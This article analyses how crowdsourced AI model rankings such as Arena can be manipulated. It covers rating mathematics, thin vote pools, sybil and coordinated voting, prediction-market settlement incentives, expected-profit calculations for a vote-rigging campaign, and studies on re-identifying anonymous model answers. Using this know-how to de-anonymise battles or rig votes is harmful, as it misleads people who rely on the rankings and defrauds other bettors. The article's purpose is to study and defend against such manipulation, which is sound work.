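# Manipulation resistance of crowdsourced AI model rankings

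## How votes become a ranking, and when the pool is thin

Crowdsourced AI model rankings are public lists that order AI models by the votes of volunteers. A visitor to a ranking site types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site combines many thousands of these choices into a single ranking. Manipulation resistance is the degree to which the ranking keeps its order when some voters try to raise or lower a particular model regardless of the quality of its answers. Manipulation is a concern because almost anyone can vote, and there is no way to prove from a single vote that the voter was sincere.

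Arena is the best known of these sites. It began in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published its first leaderboard in *Chatbot Arena* on 3 May, using about a week of votes. The project became a company, LMArena, in 2025 and took its present name in January 2026. In a post of 29 June, Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. The Next Web (2026) reported far fewer votes the same day, at more than 10 million evaluations. Arena's figure fits its leaderboards better, since LMArena's *Image Edit Arena* (2026) alone had 22.1 million votes in January.

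Voting is free. Arena makes its money from AI Evaluations, a service it has sold since September 2025 to businesses and to the laboratories whose models it ranks. By June 2026 the service's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million, though The Next Web noted that customers pay by use, so this is not recurring revenue in the usual sense. In October investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

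### One battle, from prompt to vote

An interaction is any prompt that a user submits to the platform. The ranking depends on one kind of interaction, the battle, in which the user sees two anonymous answers to the same prompt and may vote for one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method in full. The platform draws two models and shows their answers side by side. It supplies no prompts, so users write their own. A user who cannot decide can keep chatting with both models until they prefer one, or press "tie" or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. The platform also discards conversations that contain the name of a model or its maker, because an answer that includes the model's name is no longer anonymous.

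Chiang and colleagues drew pairs at random, giving each pair a probability proportional to how much one more vote would shrink the uncertainty about it. Under this rule, a pair with 100 votes comes up about thirty times as often as an equally noisy pair with 1,000. New models therefore collect votes quickly, as the designers intended, and anyone hoping to be shown a particular new model does not have to wait long.

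In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one model, into battles between two randomly drawn models, and since 12 May it has counted the votes from those battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reported that these voters favoured the answer on the left and favoured models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena corrected for both biases on its text, vision, search and document boards by adding a term for each to the statistical fit.

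### From votes to scores

A plain win rate would be unfair to models that happened to draw strong opponents. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a method for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each model a strength, here *a* for model A and *b* for model B, and sets the chance that A wins at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Only the differences between strengths matter, so adding the same number to every model's strength changes nothing. Maximum likelihood estimation fits all the strengths at once by finding the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. A model's fitted strength is its Bradley–Terry score.

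To make the scores readable, Arena puts them on the scale that chess players know. Multiplying a strength by 400 / ln 10, about 173.7, and adding a constant gives rating points, and the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is A's lead in points. A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds. A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64% of its battles, a lead of 10 points 51.4%, and a lead of one point 50.1%.

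The Bradley–Terry formula does not account for ties. Arena handled this in December 2023 by counting a tie as half a win and half a loss, which pulls the two models' scores closer together. Chiang and colleagues also weighted each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair would be shown, so a vote on a rare pair counts more than a vote on a common one. This was meant to keep the most frequently shown pairs from dominating the scores.

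Because all the ratings are fitted together, voters can change a model's lead over a rival without voting on that model. Suppose A beats B in 60% of their battles, B beats C in 60% of theirs, and A and C never meet. Odds multiply in the rating model, so the fit puts A about 141 points above C, or about 70 for each step. If a group of voters then favors C over B until their record is even, A's lead over C falls to about 70 points, although nobody has cast a new vote on A.

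Arena's first leaderboards used the online form of Elo, the chess rating system. After each battle, the winner gains K × (1 − p) points and the loser loses the same amount, where p is the winner's chance of winning implied by the ratings before the battle and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. Recent battles count for more than old ones, which suits chess players, who improve and decline, but suited language models badly. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a two-part explainer, treats dependence on the order of battles as the online method's main fault and points to a demonstration in which replaying the same battles in reverse order shifted the ratings substantially. Arena first tried tuning K, then averaged over 1,000 random shuffles of the battles, which steadied the scores but made the error bars too wide. In December 2023, Arena switched to the joint fit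 because it had the full history of battles, so it did not need to update one result at a time, and because most models do not change between battles.

Arena said it switched from online Elo to a joint fit for stability, but the switch also closed an easy route for cheating. Under online Elo with K set to 10, a model that won ten straight votes against equally rated opponents just before publication would gain about 47 points, no matter how many votes it already had. In a joint fit, ten extra wins for a model with an even record add less than a fifth of a point if it has 20,000 votes, and about seven points if it has 500.

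The assumption that models do not change can also fail, because developers can alter a hosted model without notice. When Arena separated two versions of GPT-4 that it had been counting as one, their scores were 49 points apart, at 1,201 and 1,152. Splitting versions avoids giving different models a single score, but each entry then gets fewer votes from the same pool of voters.

### How precise a score is

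A score from a finite number of votes is an estimate, and its standard error measures how far chance alone would typically move it. Take a model with 2,000 votes that wins half its battles against opponents whose strength is already well known. Its win rate has a standard error of 0.5 / √2,000, or 1.1 percentage points. Near an even record, one percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the standard error of the rating comes to roughly 8 points. For any number of votes *n*, the same steps give

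standard error ≈ 347 / √n rating points

The standard error is about 16 points at 500 votes, 8 at 2,000 and 2.5 at 20,000. Halving it takes four times as many votes. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is about ±30 points at 500 votes, ±15 at 2,000 and ±5 at 20,000. The gap between two models with 2,000 votes each is more uncertain, at about ±22 points if the two estimates are independent.

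Published intervals on the main text board follow this rule closely. On 10 June, Arena (2026) gave ±7 for a model with 8,173 votes, ±5 for one with 22,595 and ±3 for one with 61,974; the formula predicts 7.5, 4.5 and 2.7. On other boards, the formula's intervals can be far too narrow. A month earlier, on the text-to-video board of Arena (2026), a model from xAI with 108,058 votes had an interval of ±7, where the formula gives ±2. Uneven pairing is a likely cause. If most of a model's votes come from battles with a few opponents, they provide little information about how it compares with the rest, and reweighting the rarer pairs makes the result depend more on a smaller number of votes. A model's vote total can therefore overstate how precisely its place is known.

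In November 2025 Arena began to publish two figures per model, a raw rank and a rank spread. The raw rank sorts the scores and allows no ties. The rank spread is a range of possible ranks derived from the intervals. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of models whose upper end lies above this model's lower end. For example, on LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) of 12 January 2026, the third-placed model scored 1,476 ± 16, so its interval ran from 1,460 to 1,492. Its best rank was second, because only the leader, at 1,510 ± 10, lay wholly above that interval. Its worst rank was fifth, because four models had an upper end above 1,460.

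Rank spreads can be wide on big boards too. On the June text board, a model with 8,173 votes had a raw rank of 70 and a spread from 58 to 92.

A confidence interval covers only chance variation, meaning how much a score might shift with another sample of the same voters. It rests on the assumption that votes reflect what voters thought of the answers. A block of dishonest votes violates that assumption, yet it makes the interval narrower because the fit counts those votes as additional evidence.

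### Where the pools are thin

A voting pool is thin when a ranking, category or time window has so few votes per model that a small group can change the order. No fixed number of votes marks the boundary, because the gap in scores between neighbouring models also matters. Finding how many dishonest votes would overcome a given gap takes a separate calculation, but the share of the pool that a group controls is a good first guide. Fifty votes are 5% of a pool of 1,000 and 0.25% of a pool of 20,000.

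Arena's text board has a large pool of votes overall. On 22 November, Arena (2026) counted 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, an average of about 43,000 per model because each battle involves two models. Scores at the top were still close. First and second place were seven points apart, and places five to ten all scored between 1,501 and 1,507. The average also hides low vote counts for the models that someone is most likely to care about, as these boards from the first half of 2026 show.

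| Board | Date | Total votes | Models | One model on it | Published interval | Interval by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 10 June 2026 | 6,820,793 | 366 | Rank 70: 8,173 votes | ±7 | ±7.5 |
| Text-to-video | 12 May 2026 | 420,893 | 39 | Rank 2: 6,266 votes | ±9 | ±8.6 |
| Web development | 12 January 2026 | 99,992 | 34 | Rank 3: 1,691 votes | ±16 | ±16.5 |
| Image editing | 12 January 2026 | 22,128,981 | 28 | Rank 1: 25,086 votes | ±9 | ±4.3 |

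The image-editing board had the most votes and the fewest models, but one Google model in sixth place accounted for 10.2 million of those votes, while the first-place model had 25,086.

New models are the most regular source of thin pools. Arena added thirteen to the text board in September 2026, five of them on one day, not counting any variants that developers were testing privately. Each starts with no public record, and its rank draws the most attention at launch. An older model's pool can also become thin again, as it did in July when Arena reset Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards to use only votes from 1 July onwards. Since the summer, Arena (2026) has offered AutoEval, a set of automatic ratings meant for use while human votes accumulate.

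Splitting a large board by language or subject also leaves fewer votes per model. In Chiang and colleagues' data from January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. With about 240,000 votes and 50 models, a language at 2% had fewer than 200 votes per model on average, and a standard error of at least 25 points. If the same share held on today's text board, the average would be under 900 votes and the standard error about 12 points. Subject categories vary much more in size. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), the Expert category takes in 5.5% of prompts. On 22 November, by contrast, Arena (2026) had 3,086,586 votes in Software & IT Services, a third of the whole text board. The top two models there were one point apart, so a small shift in scores would reverse their order, but with so many votes, each one shifts the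 scores very little.

Boards for images, video and web pages tend to start small, but some grow large. By 1 December the image-to-video board of Arena (2026) had 2.7 million votes on 51 models, more per model than the text board. Votes per model have grown more slowly on the web development board. The research firm Sacra put that board at roughly 492,000 votes and 106 models by mid-2026. Votes had grown almost fivefold since January, but the number of models had tripled, so the average number of votes per model rose only from about 5,900 to 9,300.

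Small rival sites have the thinnest pools. In June, LLM Stats' *Best AI for Video Generation in 2026* (2026) ranked video models on 1,002 votes across three tasks. In April, LLM Stats' *Best AI for Coding* (2026) relied on 726 votes from its coding arenas, and put Qwen3.5-27B at 1,577 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1,049. If those scores are on the chess scale, they imply that Qwen beats Claude about 21 times for every loss. A gap that large is much more likely to come from a shortage of votes than from a real difference between the models. Votes from a few dozen people with a shared purpose would make up a noticeable part of either pool.

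### Fake voters, careless voters and voters with a taste

Sybil accounts are multiple accounts that one person or group controls and presents as separate voters. In coordinated voting, several accounts or people vote towards an agreed result instead of judging the quality of the answers. The two often go together, but neither requires the other. A company's staff could coordinate without sybils by voting as a bloc, each from their own real account. If one person voted sincerely from forty accounts, those accounts would be sybils, and that person's opinions would be overrepresented even though the votes weren't coordinated.

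Careless voters who click at random, perhaps to see the models' names sooner, give each model an even chance of winning. This shrinks the gaps between models and makes neighbours harder to separate, but it doesn't favour any particular model. Suppose A truly wins 60% of its battles with B, a lead of 70 points. If a fifth of the votes are coin flips, A's recorded win rate drops to 58% and its lead to 56 points. Some careless habits are biased, such as the preference for the left-hand answer in Arena's converted chats, but this bias favours whichever model appears on that side, so a correction in the fit can remove it.

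Many voters sincerely prefer long answers, neat formatting or a friendly tone, and a model that supplies them will climb the ranking. Arena addresses this with style control. Its *FAQ* explains that the Bradley–Terry fit extends easily to take extra features into account. Whether a ranking should reward style is a fair question about what it measures, but these voters are doing what the site asked, and a defence against manipulation that discarded their votes would itself bias the ranking.

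Telling the groups apart is harder than defining them, since a single vote looks the same regardless of who cast it or why. Chiang and colleagues took what they called a first step by comparing the votes from each internet address with earlier users' votes on the same pairs. This test detects unusual voters, so it can flag an enthusiast with odd preferences and may miss a cheat who votes honestly most of the time.

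## Who gains from moving a ranking, and how much

A dishonest vote takes time to cast and earns nothing by itself, so the threat to a ranking depends on who has a reason to cast one. Developers, their competitors, fans and bettors all might. Bettors have the most direct motive, because prediction markets pay cash based on what the leaderboard shows at a fixed time. However, they bet mostly on the large text board, while boards with few votes matter mainly to the developers listed on them.

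### Developers, competitors and fans

A developer gains publicity from a higher ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), a study of dishonest voting strategies, attributes "substantial promotional benefits" to higher places on the leaderboard. Those benefits are hard to price. The nearest public figure is what laboratories spend on Arena's evaluation service, which according to Sacra charges by the number of battles, votes and prompts in a campaign. This spending buys data on voters' preferences rather than a place on the leaderboard, but it shows that laboratories care a good deal about those preferences.

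Large developers can also climb more easily by tuning a model to voters' tastes than by faking votes. The data-labelling company Surge AI, a harsh critic of Arena with a commercial interest in the subject, wrote that Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to top the leaderboard, using bold text, bullet points and emojis. Votes won this way are sincere and require no false accounts, and a company caught tuning for style probably suffers less than one caught faking votes. A small developer with an unknown model on a video or coding leaderboard with few votes has more to gain from one good launch and less reputation to lose.

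A company usually gains less from lowering a rival's score than from raising its own model's score. If the leader falls four places, four companies each gain one place, even though only one of them manipulated the ranking. The exception is the company in second place, which can take the lead by raising its own score or lowering the leader's.

Fans gain only satisfaction and use their own time, which limits how many votes each will cast. Fifty fans casting ten votes each would produce 500 votes, which is about 1% of the average model's total on Arena's text board but half as many as LLM Stats had in June for all its video models combined.

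The value of publicity depends on whether people act on the ranking, and the evidence on this is mixed. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they choose models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from people they knew, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. Those who used leaderboards treated them as rough aids and distrusted the exact order, though all eight preferred rankings based on human votes over those based on fixed tests. Researchers in natural language processing mentioned pressure to match the top model on a leaderboard, while those working on privacy or human–computer interaction did not.

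Eight students and postdocs, recruited through one Canadian university and its contacts, cannot represent the people who buy AI models for companies. Sadeghi and colleagues cite earlier work in which companies often did consult these rankings when picking a model for a task. A ranking can also influence people who never look at it, if a colleague sees a model near the top and recommends it to them.

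### Bets that settle on Arena

A bettor can profit from a false ranking even if nobody believes it. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade shares that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 20 cents implies a chance of about 20%. Each market names a resolution source, the published figure that decides who wins. For a series of contracts on which company has the best AI model, that source is Arena's text leaderboard. On 27 September, *Best AI Model Odds* (Humphries, 2026) gave prices of 76 cents for Anthropic and 9 cents for OpenAI to lead at the end of the year, and 8 cents for Google to lead at the end of October.

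The Polymarket rules in Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* settle the market using the leaderboard as "checked on December 31, 2026, 12:00 PM ET", with style control off. Models are sorted "primarily by their leaderboard rank". If two models share a rank, the one with the higher Arena score wins, including decimals that the site does not display. If the scores are also identical, the company that comes first alphabetically wins, so Google would beat xAI. If the site is down at noon, the market stays open and settles on the first check after the site returns.

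Since Arena's raw ranks allow no ties, a lead of a fraction of a point should normally be enough to win the bet, even when Arena itself cannot separate the two models statistically. An auditor who checks only the default board, where style control is on, can miss a much closer race on the board used to settle the bet.

Contracts based on the same leaderboard have different terms. The January 2026 contract in Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* used score instead of rank and broke ties alphabetically. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the terms for its Arena contract, excludes any revision to the leaderboard after the contract expires. Other Kalshi terms set the expiration at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time and let the exchange review the outcome before paying. A weekly contract in Robinhood's *Top AI this week* breaks ties by score, then by number of votes, then by earlier release.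 It usually pays within an hour of settlement, which leaves very little time for an investigation.

Some contracts have no fixed check time. Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1550 on Text Arena?* pays on whichever company's model first reaches that score before 2027, so one inflated score, published on any day, could settle it. The terms bar employees of the resolution source and anyone who holds material non-public information from trading, but they do not mention people who vote on Arena.

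Markets on which company has the best AI model sometimes draw millions of dollars in trading. Traders put $7.5 million through the November 2025 contract, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November*, and Accrue recorded $29.0 million for January 2026. By June, Struct's *Will Meituan have the best AI model at the end of January* showed $1.97 million on Anthropic leading at the end of that month and $141,000 on one Claude model being the best on a single day. Lower places attract less trading. A January market on third place had drawn $129,000 from 221 traders, according to Struct's *Will OpenAI have the third best AI model*.

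Trading volume is a poor guide to how much a manipulator could win. Two long shots, Meituan and Mistral, accounted for $14.8 million of the January total, while Google, which won, accounted for $1.7 million. In December 2025, Struct recorded $447,000 of trading on "Company B", a placeholder for no real company. One account bought 47,000 of its shares at a tenth of a cent each, for $47. At that price, a site that counts shares at their $1 face value reports a thousand times as much volume as one that counts the money paid. Some of the trading may also be wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with partners to make a market look more active than it is, but a list of trades in nearly worthless shares is not enough to establish whether that happened.

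Open orders are a better guide than trading volume, because they limit how much a manipulator can buy before the price rises. In July 2026, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* listed $35,100 of liquidity and $1,000 of trading in the previous day, at a price of 3 cents. A realistic position in such a market is worth thousands of dollars, not the millions that headline volumes suggest.

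### A disputed claim of profit

In January 2025, Arena wrote that it was "not aware of any attempts to adversarially manipulate the existing leaderboard". This is its clearest public statement about attempted manipulation, and it appears as a note in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a simulation study by researchers at Google and several universities who worked with the platform on its defences. The statement covers only what Arena had detected, so it does not rule out a successful campaign that went unnoticed.

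Two months later, a Reddit user claimed to have manipulated votes on Arena and bet on the result. Commenters put the profit at between $10,000 and $15,000, and one counted two separate markets. The user also suggested that others were doing the same, "especially companies like Google". A Google employee replied that the company did not do this and that doing so would defeat the purpose of the leaderboard.

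Arena disputed the claim, saying that a script would not be enough to get past its protections, that its filters could discard votes without the voter noticing, and that it would release a test showing that such an attack fails. The post then disappeared, and one commenter said Arena had asked for its removal. Critics argued that the user had described the method in enough detail for Arena to look for the votes, yet Arena described its defences only in general terms and never said it had found and blocked those votes. They also objected to the removal because readers could no longer check the original account.

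Neither side published enough evidence to show whether the votes had any effect. A profit proves little, because people also win bets on AI models without cheating. Someone who bought at 40 cents in two unrelated markets would win both 16% of the time by luck alone, and people who lose such bets have less reason to post about them. Arena could have tested the claim by identifying the votes, fitting the scores with and without them, and comparing the two rankings at the time of settlement.

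LMArena's later defence of its integrity, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, answered criticism of how the platform samples models and lets developers test them privately. Those practices are separate from fake votes, so the response does not help with this question.

### The Spotify chart and the Kalshi payout

A better-documented case comes from music. On Monday, 29 June 2026, "Earrings" by the singer Malcolm Todd reached first place on Spotify's daily US chart after its streams rose by about 70% in a day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity*. The prediction market Kalshi was taking bets on which artists would have a US number one in June. On Wednesday, Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams (plays by bots or scripts), and the song dropped to fourth. Gil (2026) reports in *Spotify Removes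 Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets* that Kalshi had already paid out based on the original chart by then.

Another trader, Caleb Davies, was the first to raise the alarm publicly. Davies, who has made more than $1 million on prediction markets and follows music charts closely, called the jump apparent fraud on Tuesday, the day before the correction. He later put the odds of it happening by chance at 1 in 77 octillion. That figure assumes that daily changes in streams follow a bell curve, which is a bad assumption for songs that can go viral overnight, but his suspicion about the streams proved right.

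Nobody has publicly shown that a bettor bought the streams. CBS News' *Spotify removes streams of No. 1 song after suspicious Kalshi bets* reported that Spotify acted after discovering suspicious bets, but Gil found that Spotify would not confirm a link between the streams and the betting. Music Business Worldwide reported that nothing pointed to Todd or his team. Kalshi's head of enforcement told Davies that only Spotify could establish whether bots were involved, and suggested that traders might have been copying Polymarket. Davies answered that Polymarket's version of the market did not include Todd as an option.

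Castle, a company that sells bot detection, reported that Todd's chance had been trading at about 2.5% and estimated that buyers could have made around 20 times their stake. At 2.5 cents a share, the payout would be 40 times the stake, so Castle's estimate fits an average purchase price nearer 5 cents.

Semafor's *Prediction market fraud fears grow on suspicious wagers* (2026) reported that Spotify asked both exchanges to take down its logo. According to The Next Web, a source at the company said it would add checks before publishing charts. A platform in this position pays for the investigation even though it never agreed to settle anyone's bets, while the exchange collects the trading fees. Exchanges also sometimes use weak sources. Garbage Day's *Spotify And Kalshi Are Fighting Over Whether Malcolm Todd Has Fans* notes that Kalshi and Polymarket both took bets on "mindshare", an AI-generated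 score of online attention. People had found the score so easy to manipulate that its makers changed the ranking system twice before the betting began.

The law is clearest about fake activity. In an article carried by Webull, Ebersole, a former US Securities and Exchange Commission lawyer, contrasted the Spotify bots with *CFTC v. Wilson*, a 2013 case about a trading firm whose bids had influenced a settlement price. The court rejected the manipulation claim because the bids were real and reflected the firm's economic view. Bots create false activity, but Ebersole called paying real people to stream a song from real accounts "a gray area". Paid voters on Arena would raise the same difficulty, because each would be a real person whose vote no one could prove insincere.

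### What settlement manipulation in finance adds

Kumar and Seppi (1992), in *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"*, modelled this kind of scheme using a futures contract that pays cash according to the price of an asset on the final day. A manipulator first buys futures while other people's trades hide the purchase. At settlement, the manipulator buys the asset, which raises its price and the payout on the futures. The asset purchases lose money because the price falls back afterwards, but a large enough futures position more than covers the loss. In the model, even manipulators with no private information about the asset's value make a profit on average. That profit falls towards zero as more manipulators join in.

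Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, looked for the pattern in real data. The VIX measures how much traders expect US share prices to swing, and is calculated from the prices of S&P 500 options. VIX futures settle on a special reading of the index. Griffin and Shams found that trading at settlement time jumped in the options used in the calculation but not in similar options left out of it, and that the jump was larger for options with more influence on the result. Hedging and other innocent explanations fitted the data less well than manipulation. The pattern did not identify a manipulator, and Cboe, the exchange that runs the index, disputed the conclusion. Even so, the market had the structure that Kumar and Seppi's model requires, with a large volume of contracts settling on prices from a much less active market.

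Arena's votes play the role of those thinly traded options, since a bettor can take a position in one market and use votes to influence the figure that settles it. This is easier than manipulating futures in that a futures manipulator has to buy the asset at an inflated price and absorb the loss when the price falls back. A fake voter holds nothing that can lose value, so the only cost of moving the score is the cost of the voting campaign. Timing is harder for the voter, though. A trader with enough money can push a price in the last few minutes, but a voter has to wait for useful pairs to appear, and votes that miss the last leaderboard update before the check cannot affect the bet.

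The analogy is weakest on correction. If a price is too high, traders can profit by selling until it comes down. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested how well this works in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* by placing random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money site, and recording prices every hour. Other traders undid part of the change, but the effect was still visible 60 days later. Prices recovered better in markets with more traders, more volume and an outside source for the probability. The experiment changed prices but not the events being bet on, so it did not test settlement manipulation, and real money might bring faster correction. It does show that a reward for correcting errors is not enough when few people are trading.

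Arena offers no such reward. A visitor who thinks a model ranks too high earns nothing by voting against it, and doesn't know when that model is on the screen. Honest votes dilute false ones as they accumulate, but a wrong score doesn't make them arrive any faster. Someone who bet the other way does have a reason to respond, but the available response is a second dishonest campaign, and the final score would then depend on which side got more votes past the filters. Arena itself has an incentive to correct errors because its customers pay for results they need to trust, but a correction matters to a bettor only if it comes before the market settles.

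### The expected gain from a campaign

Whether a campaign is worth running comes down to a short sum. Suppose a bettor holds *N* shares that each pay $1. Without a campaign the chance of winning is *q*₀, with one it is *q*₁, and the campaign costs *C*. Then

expected gain from the campaign = (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *N* − *C*

A bettor's gain depends on how much the campaign raises the chance of winning. Castle gives the example of a campaign that raises it from 20% to 70%, which may be very profitable even though winning is still far from certain. Suppose a bettor spends $5,000 on 25,000 shares at a fair price of 20 cents each. The 50-point rise adds $12,500 to their expected value. If the campaign costs $4,000 (an assumed figure, not an estimate for Arena), the expected gain is $8,500, but the bettor still has a 30% chance of losing the full $9,000 outlay.

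If the bettor buys shares at a fair price, their expected profit equals the expected gain from the campaign. In practice, buying thousands of shares in a small market pushes up the price, and the overpayment reduces that profit. The table keeps the $5,000 stake and the $4,000 campaign fixed and varies the average price and the chance of success.

| Average price paid | Shares bought | Chance of winning with the campaign | Expected profit |
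|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 25,000 | 70% | $8,500 |
| 30 cents | 16,667 | 70% | $2,667 |
| 20 cents | 25,000 | 35% | −$250 |
| 30 cents | 16,667 | 35% | −$3,167 |

A platform that filters out most of the false votes before settlement, as in the two lower rows, can make the campaign unprofitable without stopping all of it. Filtering them after the exchange has paid leaves the profit intact. Small markets also offer some protection, because the bettor may not be able to buy enough shares to recover the $4,000. At a fair price, that takes 8,000 shares if the chance of winning rises by 50 points and 80,000 if it rises by five, which is more than an order book like the one for xAI could fill. Close races are therefore attractive targets, because a modest number of votes can produce a large rise in the chance of winning.

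Developers can do the same calculation with the value of publicity in place of the payout, but unlike an anonymous bettor, they could also lose business if they were exposed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that first place is worth $200,000 to a company and that a $4,000 campaign raises its chance of first place by 50 percentage points. The expected gain, after paying for the campaign, is $96,000. If there is also a 5% chance of exposure, which would cost the company $2 million in lost business, the expected loss from exposure is $100,000, and the campaign loses $4,000 on average.

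The contracts described above settle on the text board, where most models have plenty of votes. But a close race for first place can still involve a model with few votes, perhaps 2,000, if a new model enters near the top just before the end of a month. Both the platform and anyone planning a campaign can find out the settlement date well in advance.

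## Testing whether voters can recognise anonymous models

To manipulate a ranking, a dishonest voter must first work out which model wrote each anonymous answer, which is known as re-identification. Without clues in the battle, the voter can only guess, so anonymity is the first defence. An operator can measure how well it holds because the platform records which model wrote each answer. The operator can give a detector (a program that guesses an answer's source) exactly what a voter saw and count the correct guesses.

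### Spotting one model or naming them all

Recognising a single model is the easier task. Given a prompt and an answer, the detector predicts whether a chosen target model wrote the answer. This is enough for target-only voting, in which people vote dishonestly only when they think a battle includes the model they want to promote or demote. If the target wrote half the test answers, random guessing is 50% accurate.

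Naming every model is harder. Omnipresent voting, which means voting dishonestly in every battle, requires voters to identify both models on the screen. It works because all the scores are fitted together. With 25 equally common models, a random guess is right 4% of the time, and accuracy falls as the list of candidates grows. In *Beyond Via* (2026), a study of academic abstracts polished by AI, a classifier was right 80% to 90% of the time with two models and about 60% with four.

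A detector that scores well on a balanced test can be much less reliable in real battles, where the target model writes few of the answers. Arena had about 190 models in early 2025, so with even sampling each would write about one answer in 190. A detector that catches 95% of the target's answers and wrongly flags 5% of all others would then raise about ten false alarms for every correct one. The table gives the share of flagged answers that come from the target when a detector catches 95% of the target's answers.

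| Target's share of answers | 5% of other answers flagged | 1% flagged | 0.1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 190 | 9% | 33% | 83% |
| 1 in 20 | 50% | 83% | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 91% | 99% |

The lower rows describe small boards and new models. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, sent 100 queries to Arena on 13 October 2024. Yi-lightning and yi-lightning-lite, two models released two days later, together wrote 20% of the answers. A detector too crude for an established model could work well on new models like these, which have few votes so far. A single accuracy figure does not show this difference, so an operator should report how many of each model's answers the detector catches at a fixed, low false-alarm rate.

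### Word counts and the models of 2024

Huang, Nasr and colleagues ran the best-known test of identifying a single model from its answers in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. They gave 22 models 200 prompts in each of eight categories, including everyday English, Persian, coding and mathematics, and each model answered each prompt 50 times. For each combination of prompt and target model, they trained a simple statistical classifier on 80 answers from a balanced set of 100 and tested it on the other 20.

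On English prompts, the number of words in an answer was enough to identify its source with 67% to 78% accuracy, depending on the model. Counting how often each word appeared, regardless of order, raised accuracy to between 92% and 96%. Models were easier to identify on prompts involving mathematics, coding or languages other than English, and with the best prompts accuracy passed 95% for most models.

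These detectors had an advantage because each was trained on the models' answers to a single question. To use a detector, a voter has to submit that question on the site, so a rule against repeated prompts would make the method much harder to use.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues trained a language model to identify which of 25 models wrote an answer, using 4,000 prompts. On prompts it had not seen, its first guess was right 79% of the time, and the correct model was among its first five guesses 97% of the time. Halving the training data lowered first-guess accuracy only to 77%. If mistakes on the two answers in a battle are independent, the trained model would name both sources correctly in about 63% of battles.

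Min and colleagues also tested the classifier on answers from the live platform. They collected answers from three models in batches of 30, using two sets of questions and both familiar and new prompts. The classifier identified the correct model for 22 to 30 answers in each batch, and for 328 of 360 overall. This suggests that answers on the site carry the same traces as answers bought directly from a developer, although three models are too few to estimate accuracy for a whole leaderboard.

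### Newer text models

Those experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each against eleven other models. They gave a detector two answers to a prompt, and it had to pick the one from the target model. On new prompts written by Arena users, a detector using word counts was right 71% of the time for GPT-4o, 89% for Gemini and 85% for Claude. These rates are lower than in the earlier study, probably because the detector could no longer be prepared for one known question.

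Cho and Kim then trained a small language model to score the target's answers higher than other models' answers. They trained it on answers from a second model that they had taught to imitate the target. Accuracy rose to 91%, 100% and 95%. Closely related models were sometimes harder to separate, with 74% accuracy for GPT-4o against GPT-4o mini. Against models with similar Arena scores, the detector reached 95% for GPT-4o, 81% for Gemini and 99% for Claude.

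Two features of this test make the detector look more accurate than it would be in practice. The target was always one of the two models, while in most real battles it is absent. The researchers also ran the open models at temperature 0.7 and the commercial ones at zero, which removes most of the randomness from their answers. The detector may have partly learned to tell these settings apart.

How easily a model can be identified from its answer also depends on the task. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which of eight models from different families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, had written each answer. They were right 81% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. On a separate set of prompts, accuracy was 95% for arguments and advice but only 36% for rewriting a supplied text and 39% for combining supplied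 sources, because such tasks leave less room for a model's own style. A leaderboard for document editing would therefore protect anonymity better than one for open conversation. Telling two Llama models apart was also hard, with accuracy of 61% to 72%, against 50% for guessing.

The strongest current models can sometimes identify which laboratory's model wrote a text without any training examples. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave five models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 laboratories and asked which model had written each one, without supplying a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right laboratory for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon for about 98%. None of the five exceeded 35% on the other eight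 laboratories. The best three attributed nearly every text by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, possibly because Kimi K3 was trained on Claude's output.

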